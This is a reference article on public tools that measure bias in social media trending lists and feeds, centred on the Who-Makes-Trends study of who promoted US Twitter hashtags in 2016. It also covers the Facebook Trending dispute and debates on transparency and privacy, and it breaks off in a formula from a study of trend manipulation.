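# Public tools that show users how trending lists and recommendation feeds are biased

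## What is a biased trending list or feed, and what can a tool show?

Social media platforms show material to users mainly through trending lists and feeds. A trending list shows words, phrases or hashtags whose use has risen sharply in a short time. A feed is the stream of posts a user sees on opening the app. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what a platform shows, assembles the feed separately for each person. Both trending lists and feeds give some people a large audience and others a small one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and journalists have built public websites, dashboards and browser extensions that measure who gets that audience. These bias display tools include Who-Makes-Trends, a 2017 site that showed the gender, race and age of the people behind Twitter trends, and Split Screen, where the newsroom The Markup showed the Facebook feeds of different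 groups side by side.

### How a platform makes a trending list

Twitter, which became X in 2023, added its Trends list in the summer of 2008, and users soon began to ask why their own subjects were missing from it. In 2010, some users suspected that the company had blocked the hashtag #wikileaks. Twitter denied this and explained that its software listed a topic when the number of tweets about it rose dramatically above the level of an average day. The conversation about WikiLeaks was large, but it was not growing enough over its usual level, so the hashtag stayed off the list, although it had trended before. A community that discusses a topic steadily therefore makes it harder for that topic to trend, while a much smaller group can get a topic listed with a sudden burst of tweets.

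The current procedure has more steps. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the software splits the text of posts into phrases, often the names of people, places or organisations, and combines them with the author's location, interests and account age. It removes swear words and posts from accounts that X does not find credible, such as new accounts with few followers. It then counts the remaining phrases over several time periods and uses the counts to score how "trendy" each one is.

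Up to this point, the result can be the same for a whole country. X then tailors it to each user. The software fetches trends that fit the user's location and interests, and ranks them by a weighted sum of the trend score (40%) and a score for similarity to the user's interests (60%). Machine-learning models then reorder these trends to maximize engagement, and X uses clicks on trends to train those models further.

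X tailors some trending lists to the user, so two people in the same city may see different lists under the same name. Users can still open an untailored list for a location, and in the European Union the trends in the "What's happening" box beside the feed are untailored too. People also intervene in the lists. X may hold back a trend that contains profanity or breaks its rules, and its staff add context to some of the others. Anyone measuring "the trending list" therefore has to specify which list they measured.

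### How a recommender system builds a feed

Most feeds are produced in a similar sequence, which *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes in three stages. Its example is MySky, which the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built as an adjustable feed for the social network Bluesky. The system first gathers candidates, a few dozen posts out of millions. MySky draws them from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and subjects the user has shown interest in, and posts popular across the network. X's "For You" feed also combines posts from followed accounts with posts from the wider network, according to a copy of the technical notes that X published with its code.

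Next, the system scores the candidates. On the large commercial platforms, the score depends heavily on predicted engagement, or how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post. MySky adds a second score for how constructive a post is and lets the user set the balance between the two. In the last stage, the system adjusts the mix so that one person or subject does not fill the screen, for example by lowering a post's score when its author or topic has already appeared.

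Every stage contains a decision about what deserves attention, and Stray and DiResta conclude that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". Even chronological order, they argue, gives the most prominence to whoever posts most often. If they are right, there is no neutral feed to measure bias against, so whoever builds a tool has to choose some other point of comparison.

### Bias as a gap from a baseline

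Here, bias means a measured difference between a group's or viewpoint's share of what a platform promotes or shows and its share of a stated baseline, which is the population or feed used for comparison. Bias in this sense is not necessarily unfair. For example, the people who use a hashtag about a teenage pop singer will be mostly young, so a tool will show a large age bias that hardly anyone would object to.

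How biased a trending list appears depends on the baseline it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people aged 50 or older make up 40% of a country's population but only 12% of a platform's users. Suppose also that they make up 11% of the promoters of trending topics, meaning the users who posted on a topic before the platform listed it. They are then heavily underrepresented compared with the population, but only slightly compared with the platform's users.

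| Baseline | Aged 50+ in the baseline | Aged 50+ among promoters | Gap | Promoters' share divided by baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National population | 40% | 11% | −29 points | 0.28 |
| The platform's users | 12% | 11% | −1 point | 0.92 |

The list badly under-represents older people compared with the country's population, but it is close to even compared with the platform's own users. A builder who wants a yes-or-no answer also needs a cut-off. *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the site of nearly the same name, counts a group as under-represented when its share among promoters is below 80% of its share in the baseline. The figure comes from a rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to judge whether a company's hiring harms a minority. The invented list fails this test in the first row and passes it in the second.

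Real populations differ about as much as the invented ones. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that in the summer of 2016, people aged 40 to 64 made up 9.3% of US Twitter users but 33.2% of the US population, while Asian people made up 18.3% of users but 4.8% of the population. A trend whose promoters matched Twitter's users exactly would have had less than a third as many people aged 40 to 64 as a representative sample of the US population of the same size.

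Even these comparisons are less exact than they look. The paper's four age shares add up to 100% for Twitter users but 87% for the national population, presumably because the census figures include children under 13. Without the children, the middle-aged group's national share would be about 38%. The paper also counts only people who tweeted during those months as "Twitter users", which leaves out anyone who only read tweets.

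The right baseline depends on the question. An editor who uses the trending list to judge what the country is talking about should use the national population as the baseline. The platform's users are a better baseline for someone who suspects that the platform favours some members over others, since the platform did not choose who lives in the country. Chakraborty and colleagues chose Twitter's users, reasoning that news outlets report trends as if they reflected a representative sample of those users. For a personalised feed, a tool might instead compare what two groups see, or compare the recommended feed with a plain list of posts from the accounts a person follows.

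### Where the gap arises, and who can see it

A gap can arise in the input (who posts, likes and clicks) or in the selection rule that turns this activity into a list or ranking. The output, which is what the platform shows to each group, can then differ between groups even when they use the same service. Chakraborty and colleagues drew this distinction because most earlier work on trends had studied the output, and they wanted to study the people whose activity the algorithm uses.

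Outsiders can see part of the input. Chakraborty and colleagues collected a 1% random sample of all tweets, which Twitter offered to developers at the time, and requested the list of US trends every five minutes. This let them separate promoters from adopters, the users who posted on a topic only after Twitter had listed it. Such work depends on the platform sharing its data, and it still misses part of the input because clicks are not public.

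A list is easy to record when everyone in a place gets the same one, because anyone can save a copy each hour. A personalised feed appears only on one person's screen, so to observe it researchers need a user panel (people who let them record what the platform shows them) or test accounts (automated accounts that imitate users).

The selection rule is the hardest part to observe. Outsiders mostly have to infer it from its inputs and outputs, and the inference is often weak. For example, a tool may find that few promoters of trends belong to some group. Members of that group may post less than other users, post steadily when the rule favors bursts of posts, or have newer accounts that a credibility filter removes. The tool could display the same number in each case.

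### The Facebook Trending dispute of 2016

Facebook introduced a Trending box in 2014. Software proposed topics and human reviewers approved them. On 9 May 2016 Gizmodo quoted an unnamed former worker who said that staff had "routinely suppressed news stories of interest to conservative readers". Reuters reported the allegation the same day in Fortune's *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). John Thune, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook to explain. He was concerned, among other things, that its public descriptions of an objective algorithm could mislead users, according to the committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*.

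In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), reported that the company's internal investigation had found no evidence of systematic political bias and that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. He could not fully exclude isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

The approval rates are decent evidence of how reviewers treated the topics, but much weaker evidence of whether the list was biased. If the pool of proposed topics already leaned one way, reviewers who treated both sides alike would have passed that lean on to the list. There was reason to wonder about the pool, because Facebook had supplemented its algorithm with a list of news sources and had rated a topic's importance by its prominence on ten outlets. Stretch said the company would drop both practices. The Benton Institute's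 *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions* records that the company also acknowledged that its guidance before July 2015 had sometimes kept out or delayed popular topics that major news organisations had not covered. Such a rule can skew a list even if the people applying it have no political intention, and nobody outside the company had the data to check for a skew.

That August Facebook made Trending more automatic. People would no longer write topic descriptions, but Facebook's *Search FYI* said that some would still confirm that a topic belonged to a real news event, so the common account that an algorithm replaced people altogether is a little too simple. Facebook laid off the whole editorial team, and two days later, on 28 August, a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly was trending, as Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm*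 reported. The story had more than 200,000 likes, and Facebook took it off the list early the next morning.

A story from a 9/11 hoax site followed. The Washington Post recorded the trending topics every hour and concluded that the automated version was poor at keeping fakes out, according to Fortune (2016). This log, made from outside Facebook, was enough to establish that false stories were appearing. To establish how much worse the list had become, the newspaper would have needed the same log from when editors worked on it. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, wrote that it had been available in only five countries and had brought news publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks on average.

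### How a display tool differs from other disclosures

A bias display tool is a public, continuously running tool that lets ordinary users look up comparisons between groups or viewpoints. An audit may make the same comparisons, but its makers usually publish it once. For example, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, August 2026) reported on a study of X's feed. Such findings apply to the period when the researchers collected their data, so someone reading them a year later cannot tell whether the feed still behaves the same way. A running tool's main benefit is that it could show whether the behavior has changed.

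Platforms offer their own explanations, mostly about single items. X adds a headline, a description or a representative post to some trends to explain why they are trending. Users can learn what the topic is about, but not who promoted it. In August 2026, X began testing a way for people to find out whether it had "shadowbanned" their posts, or quietly limited their reach (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool that will let users see*). Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file on how the ranking system affected their posts and account (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). If volunteers pooled several thousand of these files and added their age or politics, the data might reveal a gap between groups, which a single file cannot.

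Published source code gives direct evidence of the selection rule. On 13 August 2026 X published working weights and filtering code for its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, judged the release much more substantial than X's earlier ones and concluded from it that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Outsiders usually learn far less about a ranking rule, but the weights still do not give the size of any bias, because they do not show whose posts attract copied links and whose attract only likes. Measuring bias requires combining the rule with data about the people who post and read.

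The published code may also differ from the code that runs. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to open the company's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, readers of the code have to trust that it matches. A display tool that records what users actually see does not depend on that match, though it may be unable to identify which line of code, or which user habit, produced the gap it reports.

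## Why show the bias to the public at all?

Someone who has measured bias in a trending list could report it privately to the platform or a regulator. There are four arguments for showing it to the public. Readers may mistake a trend for the view of the whole public, and knowing who made it would correct them. People who see a bias in their own habits may change them. Public embarrassment may lead a company to fix the bias. Outsiders can use the figures to check what a platform claims about itself. A tool may serve some of these purposes better than others.

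### Reading a trend correctly

During the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests, supporters noticed that #occupywallstreet was missing from Twitter's Trends, even in cities where people were protesting. Some accused Twitter of censorship. In *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?*, Gillespie pointed out that the accusers assumed the list otherwise reflected public discussion accurately. Such lists, he wrote, "beg to be read as reliable measures of the public mind". Misreading the list also has consequences, because appearing on it brings a topic more discussion.

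Chakraborty and colleagues built Who-Makes-Trends on this argument. They found that most trends were promoted by an unrepresentative sample of users, although news reports assume the sample is representative. If editors knew which people had pushed a topic onto the list, they could report it as those people's concern. The paper does not test how editors or readers interpret trends, and Gillespie thought that users' understanding of the list varied, so the extent of the misunderstanding is unknown.

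An example from the paper shows how readers could benefit from seeing who promotes a trend. In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas against police killings of black men. White users, who made up 68% of US Twitter users, were 74% of the promoters of #PoliceLivesMatter but 39% of the promoters of #BlackSkinIsNotACrime. An editor who noticed only one of these hashtags would have seen only part of the country's reaction.

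One objection is that a demographic gap may reflect only a legitimate niche interest, as with a hashtag about a teenage pop singer. In Gillespie's account, Twitter's rule favoured topics that spread across several clusters of connected users. The company could instead have favoured topics that a single community discussed intensely, which would have helped #occupywallstreet. Large demographic gaps on such a list would even be a sign that the rule was working.

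Niche interests can also distort a summary of the whole list. Suppose a group makes up 14% of users and ten trends have equally many promoters. The group supplies 77% of the promoters of one trend and 7% of the promoters of each of the other nine. Its share of all promoters is exactly 14%, yet it is under-represented in nine trends. A tool that counts the trends in which a group is under-represented would report a serious problem, while a tool that averages the group's shares would report none.

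The objection does little to weaken the correct-reading argument, because someone who learns that mostly women promoted a hashtag has learned something true, whether or not the gap is unfair. The objection does count against tools that present every gap as a fault. An editor could also use the figures to dismiss a topic as a minority concern.

A more general objection is that people can see a figure without understanding it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists this among ten limits of transparency. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that an organisation can publish all its code and documents without becoming transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. It concludes that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience. A percentage is easier to read than code, but someone who does not know the baseline still learns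 little from it.

Ananny and Crawford mainly criticise the hope that looking inside an algorithm will reveal the truth about it. They recommend looking across the whole system, including the people who use it. Who-Makes-Trends did some of this by studying the people whose posts fed the algorithm, so Ananny and Crawford's critique applies less to it than to a release of source code.

### Helping people correct their own habits

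One argument for showing people bias is that they can then correct their own choices about whom to follow, read or quote. Matias (2013) observed in *FollowBias* that many influential social media users direct much more attention to men than to women without knowing it. He and Sarah Szalavitz built an app of the same name that showed people the percentage of women among the accounts they followed on Twitter.

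The app draws on theories of value consistency, which hold that confronting people with a mismatch between their values and their behaviour can prompt them to change the behaviour (summarised in *FollowBias*, Matias, Szalavitz and Zuckerman, 2017). For this to work, a person has to care about equality, fall short of it without noticing, believe the measurement and be able to act on it. *Gender Asymmetries in Reality and Fiction* (2014), an earlier study of dialogue in films and on Twitter, lends some support to the idea that people fall short of their values. It suggests, as a possible explanation of its results, that people who call themselves liberal on gender may still show a gender bias in everyday behaviour.

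The theory does not guarantee the intended response. A user can also remove the discomfort by deciding the figure is wrong or the gender of the accounts does not matter, and a user who never valued an equal balance has no mismatch to resolve. Of the two field trials of FollowBias, only the first found a change in behaviour.

Critics also object that disclosure leaves users to do work that the platform should do. Ananny and Crawford argue that transparency burdens individuals with finding information, interpreting it and judging its importance. Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, adds that the vast majority of people ignore website notices such as cookie banners. Even well-informed users may be unable to leave a dominant platform, because the people they want to reach are there.

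Guo and Wei (2026) measured part of this burden in *Behind the Feed*. They collected 210 cues (labels, explanations and controls) from the mobile apps of six large platforms. Of the 114 that concerned recommendations, only 9% appeared next to the content they described. Across all 210, users typically needed two actions to reach a cue in a menu and four to reach one in the settings, and 55% of the cues offered nothing to act on directly. Guo and Wei treat these counts as a snapshot because platforms change their interfaces often.

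FollowBias avoided much of this problem because it gave each person a single figure about a list they controlled, and they could respond by following more women. But a reader who learns that few black women promote trends can do almost nothing about it alone. Self-correction is therefore a good reason to build tools for follow lists and reading habits, but a poor reason to show the demographics of trends, except perhaps to journalists, who can choose which trends to report.

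### Embarrassing a company into acting

AlgoTransparency, a project that publishes data on YouTube's recommendations, states that its mission is to expose the impact of the most influential algorithms. It asks anyone who sees a worrying recommendation to "call it out" on Twitter. The project evidently hopes that publicity will make a company act when private complaints do not. This works only if the public notices the problem, the company fears for its reputation, and its engineers know how to fix the problem.

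Companies dislike bad publicity, and Leerssen lists a political interest in avoiding it among the reasons platforms disclose so little. This weakens the pressure argument as much as it supports it, because a company that fears embarrassment may correct its feed, or it may cut off the data that revealed the bias, which is often cheaper.

Shame also works only on those who are vulnerable to it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far resisted demands for openness. They warn that if a harmful practice continues after it is exposed, the public may become more cynical. The risk to a company also depends on the kind of bias. A finding that a list favours teenagers is unlikely to trouble anyone, but an accusation of political bias brought Facebook a letter from a Senate committee chairman within days.

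Even a willing company may not know what to change. *Impact assessment of human algorithm feedback loops*, a review on the website of the US Social Science Research Council, warns that algorithms which adapt to their users are hard to predict and that effective remedies are harder still. Facebook changed Trending in 2016 in response to criticism and made it worse. Leerssen notes, however, that pressure need not fall on the platform alone. If public data showed that a platform was recommending a harmful channel to children, critics could also turn to the channel's owner.

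### Checking what platforms say about themselves

Facebook reported in 2016 that it had found no systematic bias in its Trending box, and outsiders had no way to test that claim. The argument for independent checking is that a platform has an interest in describing itself favourably, so outsiders should be able to measure bias too.

This could justify giving data to a few approved researchers without showing it to the public. Leerssen makes the fullest case for making the data public. Academics tend to work too slowly to monitor an election as it happens, and a vetting system may shut out activists, small organisations and independent journalists. Choosing trustworthy partners is also contentious, and Facebook drew heavy criticism for including the conservative Daily Caller among its fact-checkers. Researchers who depend on a platform or a government for access may also hesitate to offend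 it. Leerssen argues that public data would rarely prove bias but could give investigators an early warning of where to look more closely. It would also let the public check the regulators.

Leerssen concedes that these benefits are "largely speculative". He was also arguing for laws that make platforms publish data. The tools in this reference mostly work without such data and observe platforms from outside, which he expects to produce incomplete and delayed data.

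Recent work strengthens the case that official disclosure is not enough. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets transparency, risk and data-access duties for large online platforms, requires regular outside audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports on Facebook and Instagram and found their methods and conclusions on user control of recommendations nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users. Some similarity is expected, since Meta owns both. A more serious criticism is that the auditors overlooked how people experience the controls. According to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), platforms are also restricting independent oversight while relying more on AI, particularly by limiting the interfaces outsiders use to collect data.

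Guo and Wei provide evidence for both sides. In their study, only 7% of recommendation cues linked to a history, log or archive where a user could check the explanation, compared with 25% of advertising cues. They attribute the difference partly to existing public archives of advertisements, which suggests that public records can make a platform's statements easier to check. But only 2% of recommendation cues gave users a way to contest a decision, and Guo and Wei warn that "visibility is not accountability". Even when an outside tool supplies the missing evidence, it cannot give users a right of appeal.

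Disclosure may also help people manipulate the rankings. Gillespie thought Twitter might be unable to explain Trends in much more detail without helping spammers, marketers and pranksters get their hashtags listed. Kemper and Kolkman cite the same concern about publishing full code, and note that even Reddit, a comparatively open company, keeps some of its code closed. The danger is smaller for a display tool, which publishes results rather than the ranking rule. But the tool itself can be manipulated if it infers race and gender from profile pictures, because someone with a few hundred fake accounts can choose pictures that make a campaign's supporters appear to have any demographic makeup.

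### Consent and surveillance

To find out whether black women are scarce among the promoters of trends, a researcher has to classify the promoters by race and gender. Chakraborty and colleagues ran Face++, a face-recognition service, on Twitter profile pictures and kept its estimates of gender, race and age for about 1.7 million US users. Those users had no chance to agree or refuse, and the paper does not discuss consent or privacy. The software sorted everyone into two genders and three races, with no category for Hispanic people, and some of its estimates were wrong.

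People who put a photograph on a profile have not thereby agreed to let a stranger's software classify them by race. It is a partial defense that the pictures were already public and that the site showed percentages for crowds, not labels for individuals. Leerssen warns that a new way to search and measure public material can create new privacy problems. Leerssen (2024) later adds, in *Outside the Black Box*, that people trying to observe platforms from outside struggle to separate public from private conversation in semi-public channels.

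Percentages also protect privacy less when the group is small. The paper's figures for #BlackSkinIsNotACrime are consistent with a group of only 57 promoters, in which the 1.75% who were middle-aged would be one person. Those promoters came from a sample of tweets, so a reader could hardly have identified that person with confidence. A tool with complete data would make identification easier. Leerssen suggests reducing this risk by publishing data only on content above a certain level of popularity.

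A further concern is that Chakraborty and colleagues recommended such systems to government agencies that want to understand public opinion "during moments of unrest", as well as to ordinary users, journalists, researchers and developers. A city government might use the figures to learn that anger about policing was widespread in one community, but a police force could use the same page to see which racial group was behind a protest hashtag. It could also apply the same method to individual accounts to draw up a list of names. The paper reports no such use and proposes no safeguard against it.

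Ananny and Crawford connect this danger to New York City's eighteenth-century "lantern laws," which made enslaved black, mixed-race and indigenous people carry lamps if they went out after dark without a white person. The laws controlled people by making them visible. A bias display tool is supposed to expose a powerful company, but a tool like Who-Makes-Trends does so by exposing the company's users. The groups it is meant to help may have the most to fear from that.

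Researchers can avoid classifying strangers by asking volunteers to state their own race and gender, but the group will be much smaller and may not resemble the platform's other users. FollowBias was only partly voluntary, since its users chose to install it but the people whose gender it counted did not choose to be counted. The objection is a strong argument against a public site that lets anyone look up the racial make-up of a protest while it is happening, though it does not rule out all measurement of demographic bias. A builder could leave such topics out with little effect on the overall findings.

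### What each argument predicts

If the correct-reading argument is right, people shown who promoted a trend should judge its support among the wider public more accurately than people shown only the trend, and editors should qualify their reports accordingly. A tool that made people distrust trends in general, including those whose promoters are representative of the public, would not count as a success.

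Self-correction should appear mainly among people who value balance and discover that they lack it. It should continue after the tool is no longer new, and it should be weak where users cannot change what they see.

If the pressure argument is right, platforms will change after a tool attracts attention, and the gap will be smaller when measured again. An apology alone, a redesign that leaves the gap in place, or a block on the tool's access to data would count against the argument.

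A tool for independently checking a platform does not need a large audience. Even if only a dozen reporters and regulators use it, it can succeed if its figures sometimes contradict the platform's claims about itself and prove accurate when checked. With so few users, however, it would do almost nothing to correct how the public interprets trends.

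## How did Who-Makes-Trends work, and what did it find?

Who-Makes-Trends let anyone look up a US Twitter trend and see the gender, race and age of the people who had posted on it before Twitter listed it. Six researchers at institutes in Germany, India and Brazil built the site, and Chakraborty and colleagues presented it at a conference in May 2017. One of the institutes, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), hosted it alongside other Twitter tools, including one for looking up users' political leaning.

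The paper's statistics come from the summer of 2016, while the site used tweets from 2017 onwards. The method was nearly the same for both.

### From tweets to people

The 1% sample that Chakraborty and colleagues collected from July to September 2016 contained more than 340 million tweets from about 50 million users. They also checked the US trending list every five minutes and recorded 11,797 topics over the same period. Of these, 5,810 were hashtags, and the rest were phrases of several words, which the researchers excluded for simplicity.

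The next step was to find out who the promoters were. Twitter did not supply its users' race, gender or age, and their profiles gave little away. An earlier study had found that 66% of users gave no proper name from which to guess a gender, and only 0.2% of the users in the 2016 sample described themselves in terms like "21 yr old". The researchers therefore relied on Face++'s reading of profile pictures. About 4 million US users had a valid link to one. Once the researchers had discarded Twitter's default picture, pictures that had since changed, and pictures with no face or several faces, about 1.7 million people remained. (Face++'s estimates of race agreed with human labellers about four times in five.)

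These 1.7 million people were also the baseline, so users whose profile picture shows a cat or a football team instead of their own face are missing from both sides of the comparison. Their absence doesn't bias the comparison if they promote trends in the same way as others of their age, race and gender, but there was no way to check this in the study.

The researchers divided users into adolescents (13 to 19), young adults (20 to 39), middle-aged people (40 to 64) and old people (65 and over). Old people made up only 0.2% of the baseline, too few to analyse.

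The main statistics cover only the 1,430 hashtags with at least 100 promoters of known gender, race and age, which is about a quarter of the hashtags and an eighth of everything Twitter listed. In a 1% sample, 100 promoters correspond to roughly 10,000 tweets or more, so the findings describe topics that already had a large following before they trended. They would not cover a topic that a few hundred people pushed onto the list in a sudden burst.

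### Three measures of the gap

The paper compares promoters with the baseline in three ways, starting with Fisher's exact test. Suppose 60 of a hashtag's 100 promoters are men, while men make up 46.9% of users. The test gives the probability that a random draw of 100 users would be at least this lopsided. If the probability is below 5%, the researchers call the difference significant. They also use a version of the test that handles more than two groups, such as three races or the combinations of race and gender.

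| Characteristics compared | Trends whose promoters differed significantly from US users |
|---|---|
| Gender | 61.23% |
| Age | 76.54% |
| Race | 80.19% |
| Gender and race | 82.44% |
| Gender, race and age | 88.25% |

If promoters were random draws from Twitter's users, only about 5% of trends would fail the test. Chance therefore cannot explain these results.

However, the test does not measure how large the differences are. With 100 promoters, the share of women must differ from the baseline by about 10 points to count as significant. With 5,000 promoters, a gap of about 1.4 points is enough, which is too small to matter to readers. The 88.25% figure therefore includes an unknown number of trends whose promoters differed only slightly from the baseline.

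Under the 80% rule, a group counts as underrepresented only if its share of the promoters is less than 80% of its share of the baseline. Black people made up 13.7% of the baseline, so their threshold was 0.8 × 13.7%, or 10.96%. The hashtag #ElectionResults fell well below that, with 7.69% black promoters. It came from an extra collection of tweets around the November 2016 presidential election. The published percentages are consistent with 9 black promoters out of 117, compared with about 16 if the promoters had matched the baseline.

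The rule gives a yes-or-no answer for one group at a time. To describe the whole crowd with one number, the researchers used a measure they call divergence. They wrote the promoters' group shares as a list of numbers, or vector, wrote the baseline shares as another, and calculated the Euclidean distance between them:

Divergence = √[(p₁ − b₁)² + (p₂ − b₂)² + …]

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the promoters, b₁ is its share of the baseline, and so on for each group. #GrowingUpInABlackChurch trended on Independence Day in 2016. Its promoters were 32.75% white, 53.29% black and 13.95% Asian, compared with a baseline of 67.9%, 13.7% and 18.3%. The differences are −35.15, +39.59 and −4.35 points. Their squares sum to about 2,822, whose square root is about 53 points. For #Freedom, which trended the same day and had promoters who were 80.21% white, the same calculation gives about 15 points.

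A list of the "most biased" trends ranked by divergence would tend to feature hashtags promoted disproportionately by minorities, even if hashtags that had no minority promoters were more common. White people already make up two-thirds of the baseline, so a group of promoters cannot differ very much from it by being whiter. A hashtag with only white promoters would have a racial divergence of about 39, which is lower than that of #GrowingUpInABlackChurch, where barely half the promoters were black.

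### Which groups were missing

Women made up 53.1% of the baseline, yet they were under-represented in more trends than men were. The 80% rule does not explain this, since women's share had to fall 10.6 points below the baseline to count as under-representation, and men's only 9.4. The paper charts the results for each group without stating the numbers, but a follow-up, *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018), applied the same rule to hashtags from July 2017 and gives approximate figures. Under almost all the methods of choosing trends that it compared, women were under-represented among the users of more than 40% of the chosen hashtags, and men among the users of only about 15%.

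Black and Asian users were also under-represented in the 2016 trends, as were adolescents and middle-aged users, while young adults were over-represented. Black women were the most under-represented combination of race and gender. When the researchers added age, middle-aged black women were the most under-represented, although very small groups like this one also fall below the threshold more often by chance.

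The result for Asian users depends on the paper's use of Twitter's users as the baseline. If 12% of a trend's promoters were Asian, Asians would count as under-represented, even though 12% is two and a half times their share of the country's population.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare these gaps with the "glass ceiling" that keeps women out of senior jobs. The comparison suggests a barrier, but the data do not show whether Twitter's rule or users' own habits produced the gaps.

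### Where the gap comes from

*Equality of Voice* partly separates these explanations. It treats each 15-minute period on Twitter as an election in which hashtags are the candidates and tweets are the votes. In July 2017, about 3,000 hashtags competed in each period. On average, only 0.052% of the 15 million users in the data took part. Of those who did, just 35% used a single hashtag once, and the others in effect voted several times. Most winning hashtags had the support of less than 0.001% of users. The true shares must have been higher, since the researchers saw only a sample of the tweets, but a small and very active minority was plainly deciding the result.

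The paper then tests whether a different electoral system would choose less biased trends. In its invented example, 100 voters fill two places from five candidates. An extreme candidate is the first choice of 22 voters. The other 78 rank that candidate last and split their first choices 30, 9, 20 and 19 among four moderate candidates. If the places go to the two candidates with the most first choices, the extreme candidate comes second and wins one.

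Under the single transferable vote, a candidate needs 34 votes to win. The candidate with 9 votes drops out, and those votes go to the voters' next choice, who now has 39 and is elected. The winner's five surplus votes go to the candidate with 19, who now has 24. The candidate with 20 is now last and drops out, and those votes also go to the candidate with 24, who reaches 44 and wins the second place. The extreme candidate never gets more than 22 votes.

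To try this on Twitter, the researchers had to guess how people who had not tweeted would rank the hashtags. They based their guesses for 300,000 users on which experts each user followed. The transferable vote selected hashtags whose users, as a group, were less demographically biased than with any other method tested, and women were under-represented about as rarely as men. The selection rule is therefore at least part of the cause, since a different rule would have produced a more balanced list from the same candidates. But this result comes from a simulation that depends on the guesses, which the researchers checked with only ten volunteers. The volunteers' rankings agreed with the guesses fairly well.

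### What the hashtags were about

Many of the lopsided trends in the 2016 data simply reflected niche interests. Most promoters of #playstationmeeting were men, and most promoters of #BacheloretteFinale, about a television show, were women. #OneAfricaMusicFest was popular mainly among black users, and #QueenHwasaDay, about a Korean singer, among Asian users. Middle-aged people disproportionately promoted political hashtags such as #HillaryHealth and #TrumpInDetroit.

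The tool was more informative when one event produced several rival hashtags, as the Dallas shooting of July 2016 did. The racial shares below are from Chakraborty and colleagues, and the last column applies their divergence formula to those shares. These figures are illustrative, because several of the hashtags had far fewer than 100 identified promoters (the shares for #BlackLivesMatter are consistent with as few as 14).

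| Hashtag | White | Black | Asian | Racial divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #BattleBots | 69.4% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 3 |
| #PoliceLivesMatter | 73.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 8 |
| #DallasPoliceShootings | 77.7% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 12 |
| #PrayForPeace | 78.4% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 15 |
| #AllLivesShouldMatter | 47.4% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 25 |
| #BlackSkinIsNotACrime | 38.6% | 38.6% | 22.8% | 39 |
| #BlackLivesMatter | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 59 |
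| *All US Twitter users* | *67.9%* | *13.7%* | *18.3%* | *0* |

The racial make-up of promoters clearly differed between hashtags. But #PoliceLivesMatter, which the paper attributes to young or middle-aged white users, was close to the baseline by race, and black users' share of its promoters almost equalled their share of Twitter users. Its age profile was more unusual, with middle-aged users making up 18.4% of promoters, about twice their normal share. #PrayForPeace also stood out by gender, as 65% of its promoters were women. Two-thirds of the promoters of #BattleBots, which trended after police killed the gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, were men.

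The paper's own descriptions show how easily such figures can be misread. It describes #AmericaWasNeverGreat, an Independence Day trend, as promoted by middle-aged black people. In its table, 63% of the promoters were white and only 11% were middle-aged. Black and middle-aged people were *over-represented* compared with the baseline, but most of the promoters were neither. The paper also describes #PresidentTrump as promoted by middle-aged white men, although more than half of its promoters were women. If the researchers who designed the measure could confuse "more than usual" with "most", a hurried reader of the site could too.

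### Did listing a topic spread it to a wider public?

Chakraborty and colleagues also looked at adopters, the people who posted on a topic after Twitter had listed it. On average, adopters were closer to the baseline than promoters. The researchers conclude that much wider groups of people take up a topic once it trends, and they see this as a sign of the trending list's influence. If they are right, getting onto the list is valuable, and it matters more which groups get their topics onto it.

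A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that the trending list caused a hashtag to reach new kinds of people. A hashtag growing fast enough to trend would probably have reached them anyway, through followers, news reports and the event it refers to. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers need hashtags that trended without any outside event driving them.

*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) found such hashtags in manipulation campaigns in Turkey and India. In Turkey, attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked accounts to tweet a hashtag simultaneously and deleted the tweets within seconds, so the hashtag appeared on the trending list with hardly any visible tweets behind it. The study covers 418 of these hashtags from July 2019. In India, volunteers for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) arranged over WhatsApp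 to post prepared tweets at a set time during the 2019 election. The study covers 75 of these campaigns.

The researchers removed the manipulators' tweets and divided the remaining users in two. Anyone who followed an account that had already used the hashtag counted as having seen it through their network. Everyone else, they assumed, had found it on the trending list. They then estimated how the number of tweets changed when Twitter listed the hashtag, using this model:

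log E(Y) = α + λD + τt + γ(D × t) + βE + ξ

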